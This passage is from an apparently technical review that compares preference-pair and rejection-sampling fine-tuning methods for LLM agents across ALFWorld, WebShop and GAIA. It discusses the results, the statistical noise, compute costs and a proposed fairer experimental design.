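| Gao and colleagues, 7B | GPT-4o's best runs | ALFWorld, new rooms (134) | 73.6 | 72.6 | 77.9 | IPR 78.1 |
| Same | Same | WebShop (200) | 31.8 | 33.5 | 33.2 | IPR 33.7 |
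| Same | Same | InterCodeSQL (200) | 65.2 | 66.3 | 67.0 | IPR 67.2 |
| Gao and colleagues, 1.5B | Same | ALFWorld, new rooms (134) | 58.0 | 61.0 | 66.4 | IPR 66.7 |
| Same | Same | WebShop (200) | 26.0 | 28.2 | 28.0 | IPR 27.8 |
| Same | Same | InterCodeSQL (200) | 54.3 | 56.7 | 57.7 | IPR 57.2 |
| Song and colleagues, 7B | 1,938 | WebShop, reward (200) | 63.1 | 63.6 | 67.4 | Step-wise ETO 62.8 |
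| Xiong and colleagues, 7B | 1,624 | WebShop, reward (200) | 60.2 | 63.6 | 67.4 | IPR 71.3 |
| Same | 1,500 | InterCodeSQL, reward (200) | 54.9 | 56.3 | 57.2 | IPR 61.3 |
| Same | 2,851 | ALFWorld, new rooms (134) | 67.2 | 66.4 | 72.4 | IPR 74.7 |

CSO has the clearest lead over RFT. Its agent answered 51 GAIA questions correctly, compared with 36 for RFT and 37 for the agent before either kind of training. Most of the difference comes from the middle level of difficulty, where CSO answered 25 of 52 questions correctly and RFT 15. On the 12 hardest questions, CSO got two right and RFT one. CSO's agent scored above GPT-4.1 (45.6%), and its training closed about half the gap between the original agent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (62.1%), which had served as its expert and judge.

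Gao and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from IPR. Averaged over all their tests, it beat RFT by 1.7 points with the smaller model and 1.6 with the larger. These gaps exceed the variation between seeds, so IPR probably helps a little. But almost all the gain came from household tasks. In the online shop, IPR and RFT solved nearly the same number of tasks.

The IPR results from 2024 look better partly because they are the best of several rounds of training. After one round, IPR's shopping reward equalled RFT's, and its database reward was only 0.3 points higher. Gao and colleagues collected their data only once, so their experiment resembles that first round, and the two studies agree more closely than it appears from their headline scores. IPR may therefore need repeated rounds of fresh data to clearly outperform RFT.

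The two 2024 papers are also not independent. The RFT and ETO scores for WebShop and ALFWorld in the IPR paper exactly match those in the ETO paper, although the IPR paper used fewer expert runs and its SFT agent scored lower on WebShop. Xiong and colleagues probably copied these baselines instead of retraining them. They did compare IPR with ETO on three other models, and IPR scored 2.3 to 5.8 points higher, but they gave no RFT scores for those models.

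### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

RFT's weakness is clearest on tasks unlike those in training. In new rooms in ALFWorld, RFT did slightly worse than SFT in the ETO paper and with Gao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. It beat SFT only with their smaller model, by 3 points. ETO beat RFT in new rooms by 5 to 6 points in all three cases. In familiar rooms, ETO's lead over RFT was just as large in the ETO paper but only 1.2 points with Gao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model.

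The difference is larger still in ScienceWorld. Song and colleagues tested agents on new variations of the training tasks, such as boiling lead instead of water. ETO's average reward on these was 65.0, compared with 54.3 for RFT. On familiar variations, ETO scored 73.8 and RFT 71.6.

This may be because RFT gives the agent more practice in routines that already work on the training tasks, without showing it where those routines go wrong. This advantage doesn't depend on locating the error, since ETO uses whole runs and still scored within 0.3 points of IPR in new rooms with both of the newer models.

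### Where step-level pairs failed

The worst result for step-level pairs comes from the same paper as ETO. Song and colleagues built a step-wise version in which the agent follows an expert's run up to some step, chooses the next action itself and finishes the task. They compared its final reward with the expert's and used the two actions at that step as the pair. With the settings that had worked for whole runs, the agent's shopping reward fell from 63.1 to 8.3. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth and raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 brought it back to 62.8, about where it had started. Mixing both kinds of pair gave 64.3, below the 67.4 from whole-run pairs alone.

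The labels in this version were very unreliable. The expert's action received the reward of a recorded run that had passed a filter for high reward, while the agent's action received the reward of a single new attempt. The SFT agent fully solved only 33% of shopping tasks, so if the expert's run had earned full marks, an equally good action by the agent near the start of a task would still lead to a lower reward about two times in three. Many of the rejected actions must have been sound. IPR builds its comparisons in almost the same way, but it finishes the task five times from each action with the same model. It also adds an SFT loss and includes the continuations in the pairs, so the better labels may not explain all of its success.

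Pairs also fail when the agent can't yet do the task. When Song and colleagues trained an untuned model only on its own attempts, ETO alone lowered its shopping reward from 17.9 to 12.5, while RFT raised it to 48.4 and running ETO after RFT raised it to 51.2. RFT produced nearly all of the improvement, and the last 2.8 points could be noise because the test had only 200 tasks.

Chen and Yuille found the same problem with pairs of single actions. When they removed the initial SFT stage from Agentic-DPO, two models scored 0.0% on a tool-use test because the software could not parse any of their actions. A preference loss can train a model to favor the better of two actions, but it doesn't reliably teach the format of a valid action.

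The Step-DPO results show the limits of a judge's scores. Step-DPO improved on the starting agent by 7.1 points, or about three questions, on the easiest GAIA level, but gained nothing on the two harder levels. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge becoming less accurate as the reasoning gets more complex. CSO used the same judge and improved on the middle level, which supports their explanation, although CSO also used fewer pairs and took its better actions from an expert.

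Training on whole-run pairs has also scored lower than RFT. ETO scored far below RFT in the WebShop tests by Lan and colleagues, and DPO scored slightly below fine-tuning on successes alone in the mathematics experiments with negative-aware training. Adding failures to the training data therefore does not guarantee an improvement, even when an expert supplies the successful runs.

### Unequal help and unequal budgets

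CSO learned from new actions by Claude, while RFT in the same study learned only from the agent's own successes. The starting agent had already trained on 47,000 runs, so a few more successes on the same pool of tasks could add little. Part of CSO's lead over RFT therefore comes from renewed access to a stronger model rather than from preference pairs.

The closest match to RFT is the version of CSO in which the agent supplied both actions in each pair. It correctly answered 42.7% of the GAIA questions, eight more questions than RFT. This is the best evidence that pairs can beat RFT without an expert's actions. But Claude still selected the steps for these pairs, and RFT had no such help.

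A better control would be to fine-tune the agent on CSO's chosen actions and leave out the rejected ones. Both agents would then learn from the same expert, and any difference would come from training against the rejected actions. Two experiments described earlier include a similar control, with mixed results. Adding failed branches helped a great deal in Ko and colleagues' tests. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DPO beat fine-tuning on the better action alone in shopping and science tasks but did worse in household tasks.

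CSO also uses more compute than RFT. Li and colleagues estimate the compute for Step-DPO, ETO and CSO, but not for RFT. They assume 123,000 training tasks and an average run of 1,381 tokens, so sampling one run per task takes about 170 million tokens. RFT needs only this sampling. CSO needs it too, plus about 168 million tokens for scoring and rollouts, and more for the alternatives that the expert writes at every step. With the same number of tokens, RFT could sample each task at least twice. For the same money, it could probably draw many more samples, because a commercial model processes many of CSO's extra tokens.

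The imbalance is much greater for IPR. In ALFWorld, Gao and colleagues needed about 30,000 model calls and just over an hour to generate ETO's data for their smaller model. IPR's step-level pairs took about 750,000 calls and more than six hours. The two agents performed almost identically: the ETO agent scored 65.5% in familiar rooms and 66.4% in new ones, and the IPR agent scored 65.2% and 66.7%.

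ETO samples one run per task, so RFT could sample about 25 with IPR's budget. For a task that the agent solves 10% of the time, sampling 25 runs instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 10% to 93%. The published comparisons don't show whether step-level pairs would still outperform RFT with that many samples.

Tuning can favour the new method as well. Xiong and colleagues searched over learning rates and values of $\beta$ for IPR, and reported the best of several rounds for both IPR and ETO. RFT has fewer settings, but it still benefits from tuning the number of runs sampled, successes kept per task and training rounds. Without the SFT loss, IPR lost its lead and scored below RFT in all three environments.

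### How much of the gap could be noise

The earlier formula for auditing a judge also gives the uncertainty of a test score. An accuracy of 45% on GAIA's 103 text questions has a standard error (the 95% margin of error divided by 1.96) of 4.9 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 6.8 points if the errors are independent. CSO's 14.6-point lead over RFT is about 2.1 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of a real difference. IPR's lead over RFT is 1.4 standard errors, the lead of the agent-only pairs is 1.2, and CSO's lead over IPR is only 0.7.

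With the XBench questions added, CSO answered 80 of the 203 questions across both tests, IPR 70 and RFT 56. CSO's lead over RFT is now 2.5 standard errors, IPR's lead over RFT is 1.5, and CSO's lead over IPR is 1.0. The data support the claim that CSO beat this version of RFT, but they don't establish that verifying single actions is better than IPR's approach.

These calculations are somewhat pessimistic because every agent answered the same questions. Suppose that, on a test of $n$ questions, one method alone succeeds on $b$ of them and the other alone succeeds on $c$. The gap between them is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is about

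$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If CSO alone answered 25 questions correctly and RFT alone answered 10, the standard error would be 5.6 points instead of 6.8, and CSO's lead would be 2.6 standard errors. Publishing per-question results would let readers calculate this with the real numbers.

Agents' scores also vary when they repeat the same test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models with two kinds of agent software. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run it came from. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model always pick its most likely output. They warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise. Slinko and colleagues also found a difference of up to 4.8 points between two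 evaluations of one model.

Both of those measurements come from a test with 500 tasks. If GAIA questions are about as unpredictable as coding tasks, a single evaluation on 103 questions would have a standard deviation of at least 3.3 points. Live web search adds more randomness because results can change from day to day.

Li and colleagues based their scores on three runs, which should reduce this noise. But nearly all their GAIA scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers, which would be very unlikely if they were averages of three runs. They may be the median or the best of the three, in which case the repeated runs reduced the noise less than averaging would have.

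A ranking from a small test can reverse on a larger one. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an evaluation on 36 examples in which the order of the results changed when the test grew to 500. Several of the differences between the training methods above amount to fewer than ten tasks. In the original WebShop results, for example, ETO fully solved 37.5% of tasks and RFT 34.5%, a difference of six tasks out of 200.

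### Single actions, segments and whole runs

The studies that compare pair sizes give some support to units smaller than a whole run, though not always the smallest. Gao and colleagues argue that single steps are too small for many skills. To fetch an apple from a fridge, for example, an agent must go to the fridge, open it and take the apple, and the value of these actions becomes clear only when it has done them all. Estimating a value for every step also spreads the rollouts over many points, which makes each estimate noisy.

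Hierarchical preference learning (HPL) divides an expert's run into short segments. From the start of each segment, the agent generates its own version with the same number of actions. HPL estimates how useful each version was by running five rollouts from its end, then trains the agent on the pair with DPO. It combines this with the SFT loss, whole-run pairs and IPR's step-level pairs.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, HPL averaged 67.3% when GPT-4o divided the runs into meaningful sub-tasks, compared with 63.8% for IPR and 62.2% for RFT. Cutting each run into three equal parts instead gave 65.2%, which suggests that much of the benefit depends on where the segments begin and end. Removing the segment-level loss hurt performance more than removing either of the other preference losses.

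However, HPL also changes the order of training. It starts with short segments where the expert's version is much better than the agent's, then adds longer segments and closer comparisons. In a separate test, HPL scored 67.8% with this schedule and 65.3% without it, so more than half of its lead over IPR may come from the order of the examples. HPL also takes a lot of compute. The segment comparisons took about 200,000 model calls in ALFWorld, and the full method needs the 750,000 calls for IPR's pairs as well.

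The evidence for single-action pairs comes from Chen and Yuille, who compared Agentic-DPO with ETO, which pairs whole runs, on three model sizes using three seeds. Agentic-DPO led by 4 to 8 points on average. The largest gap was on customer-service tasks with the 9-billion-parameter model, where Agentic-DPO scored 41.4% and ETO scored 20.9%. The standard deviation between seeds was 3.5 points for Agentic-DPO and 11.8 for ETO. Training on whole-run pairs seems to be much less stable there, as expected if each pair lowers the probability of dozens of good actions along with the mistake.

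Agentic-DPO writes each example in several formats, which explains part of this lead. On a tool-use test, the smallest model scored 88.0% when trained on single-action pairs without the extra formats, and 85.3% when trained with ETO. When the test changed details such as tool names, the scores were 76.6% with single-action pairs and 81.3% with ETO. Chen and Yuille didn't use RFT as a baseline, so their study can't show whether either kind of pair beats it.

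Chen and colleagues studied a different question with TGPO, their method that merges recorded web runs into a tree. They tested whether it is better to compare two actions from the same page or to label each action separately as good or bad. TGPO compares them and gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in reward. It solved 38.4% of tasks on the harder dataset, 4 points more than with separate labels from the same tree. On the easier dataset it solved 78.6%, a gain of 1 point, which could easily be noise.

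These models have between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters. The main exception is Agent Q, the 70-billion-parameter web agent described earlier. Training it on pairs scored by measured results beat RFT by 8 points. That result is encouraging for larger models, but it comes from one restaurant-booking site and a model that is now more than two years old.

### When pairs should help

A simple calculation shows when RFT should be enough without any search for errors. Suppose a task depends on one decision. The agent chooses the wrong action with probability $m$ and then succeeds with probability $b$. If it chooses the right action, it succeeds with probability $g$. The share of its successful runs that contain the right action is

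$$\frac{(1-m)\,g}{(1-m)\,g + m\,b}.$$

In the teapot run, the success rate is 90% after the right action ($g$) and 5% after the mistake ($b$). If the agent makes the mistake 60% of the time, it solves the task in 39% of its attempts, and 92% of those successes contain the right action. Filtering by outcome, without locating the mistake, would therefore raise the rate of correct choices from 40% to 92% if the agent learned to copy its successes exactly.

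Now suppose the agent makes the mistake 98% of the time. Only 27% of its successful runs contain the right action, and ten attempts have a 17% chance of producing at least one successful run that contains it. RFT would then have almost no useful runs to train on. Pairs made only from the agent's own actions have a similar problem, because five sampled alternatives would include the right action only 10% of the time. An expert can supply the right action, which may be why CSO worked better with the expert's actions than with the agent's own.

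Step-level pairs should therefore be most useful for correcting mistakes that the agent makes nearly every time, if an expert can show it what to do instead. The calculation does not account for learning across tasks. If the agent sometimes makes the same decision correctly on easier tasks, RFT can train it on those successes, and the improvement may carry over to harder tasks.

The following table lists the conditions that favour pairs and how well the experiments support them.

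| Condition | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can already act in the right format | Tested in two studies | Training on pairs alone failed in both |
| The loss protects the chosen action | Tested | IPR fell below RFT without its SFT term |
| Rollouts confirm the better action | Tested in one study | CSO scored 49.5% with rollouts and 43.6% without |
| An expert supplies the better action | Tested in one study | CSO scored 49.5% with the expert's actions and 42.7% with the agent's |
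| The agent will face unfamiliar tasks | Tested, but whole-run pairs helped almost as much | In new rooms, IPR beat RFT by 5 to 8 points and ETO beat it by 5 to 6 |
| RFT no longer improves the agent | Inferred | RFT helped an untuned shopping agent greatly and a well-trained GAIA agent not at all |
| Runs are long, with one clear error | Inferred | A single mistake gets a smaller share of the loss in a longer run |
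| The environment restarts cheaply | Inferred | Rollouts account for most of IPR's extra cost |

The inference about long runs needs testing most. It follows from the formula for whole-run pairs, but the dilution in that formula doesn't affect RFT, which doesn't push down any actions. Long runs could also make step-level pairs worse, because judges locate errors less accurately and rollouts take longer. None of the comparisons with RFT above varied run length while holding everything else fixed.

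### A fairer test

A fair test would start from one fine-tuned agent and one pool of training tasks, and train five versions:

1. RFT on the agent's own successes, with the whole sampling budget spent on more attempts.
2. RFT on the agent's successes, plus fine-tuning on the better actions that an expert proposes at located errors.
3. DPO on step-level pairs, with the same expert actions as the chosen halves and the agent's mistakes as the rejected halves.
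4. DPO on pairs from random steps of the same failed runs, again with the expert's action as the chosen one.
5. DPO on whole-run pairs.

If step-level pairs beat fine-tuning on the same expert actions, the rejected half of each pair is useful. If they also beat pairs from random steps, locating the error is useful. The random steps should match the located ones in number and position in the run, because early and late decisions may differ in value. ETRO's random-boundary control is the closest existing example, but it tested reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs.

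Each version should have the same total budget, including the judge, the expert, the rollouts and the training. Money or processor time is a better unit than tokens, since a token from a large commercial model costs far more than one from a small agent. The budget for expert help should also be the same in every version that uses it. In plain RFT, that part of the budget would go to more attempts by the agent. Testing two or three budget levels would show whether pairs are best only when samples are scarce.

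Every version should also get the same number of trial settings, including the number of rounds. The researchers should choose among these settings on validation tasks and use the final test tasks only once. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a controlled comparison of GRPO and RFT, is a useful precedent because it registered its hypotheses and design in advance and released its code, trained weights and the results for every seed.

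The test must be large enough to detect a realistic gain. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating the required size beforehand. Suppose that exactly one of two methods succeeds on a share $\delta$ of the tasks and that the true gap between them is $d$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, with one attempt per task, the number of tasks must be about

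$$n = \frac{7.84\,(\delta - d^2)}{d^2}.$$

If the methods get different results on 25% of tasks, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 190 tasks, and detecting a 5-point gap takes about 780. GAIA's 103 text questions would be enough to reliably detect only gaps of 13 points or more. Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed, because it removes some of the randomness in each result.

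Each method also needs to be trained with several seeds. In the JetBrains study, scores differed between seeds by 1.1 points on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about one point. Seed variation alone then gives the difference between two methods a standard error of 0.8 points with three seeds per method, or 0.6 with five. Three seeds are therefore enough to detect a gap of 5 points, but not the gap of under 2 points between IPR and RFT, unless the variation turns out to be smaller.

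The held-out tasks should include familiar and unfamiliar kinds, and some should need dozens of steps. Researchers should remove any tasks with faulty outcome checks. Running the whole comparison twice would also help. Starting from an agent trained only on expert runs would show whether step-level pairs can replace RFT, and starting from an agent that RFT no longer improves would show whether the pairs add anything after it.
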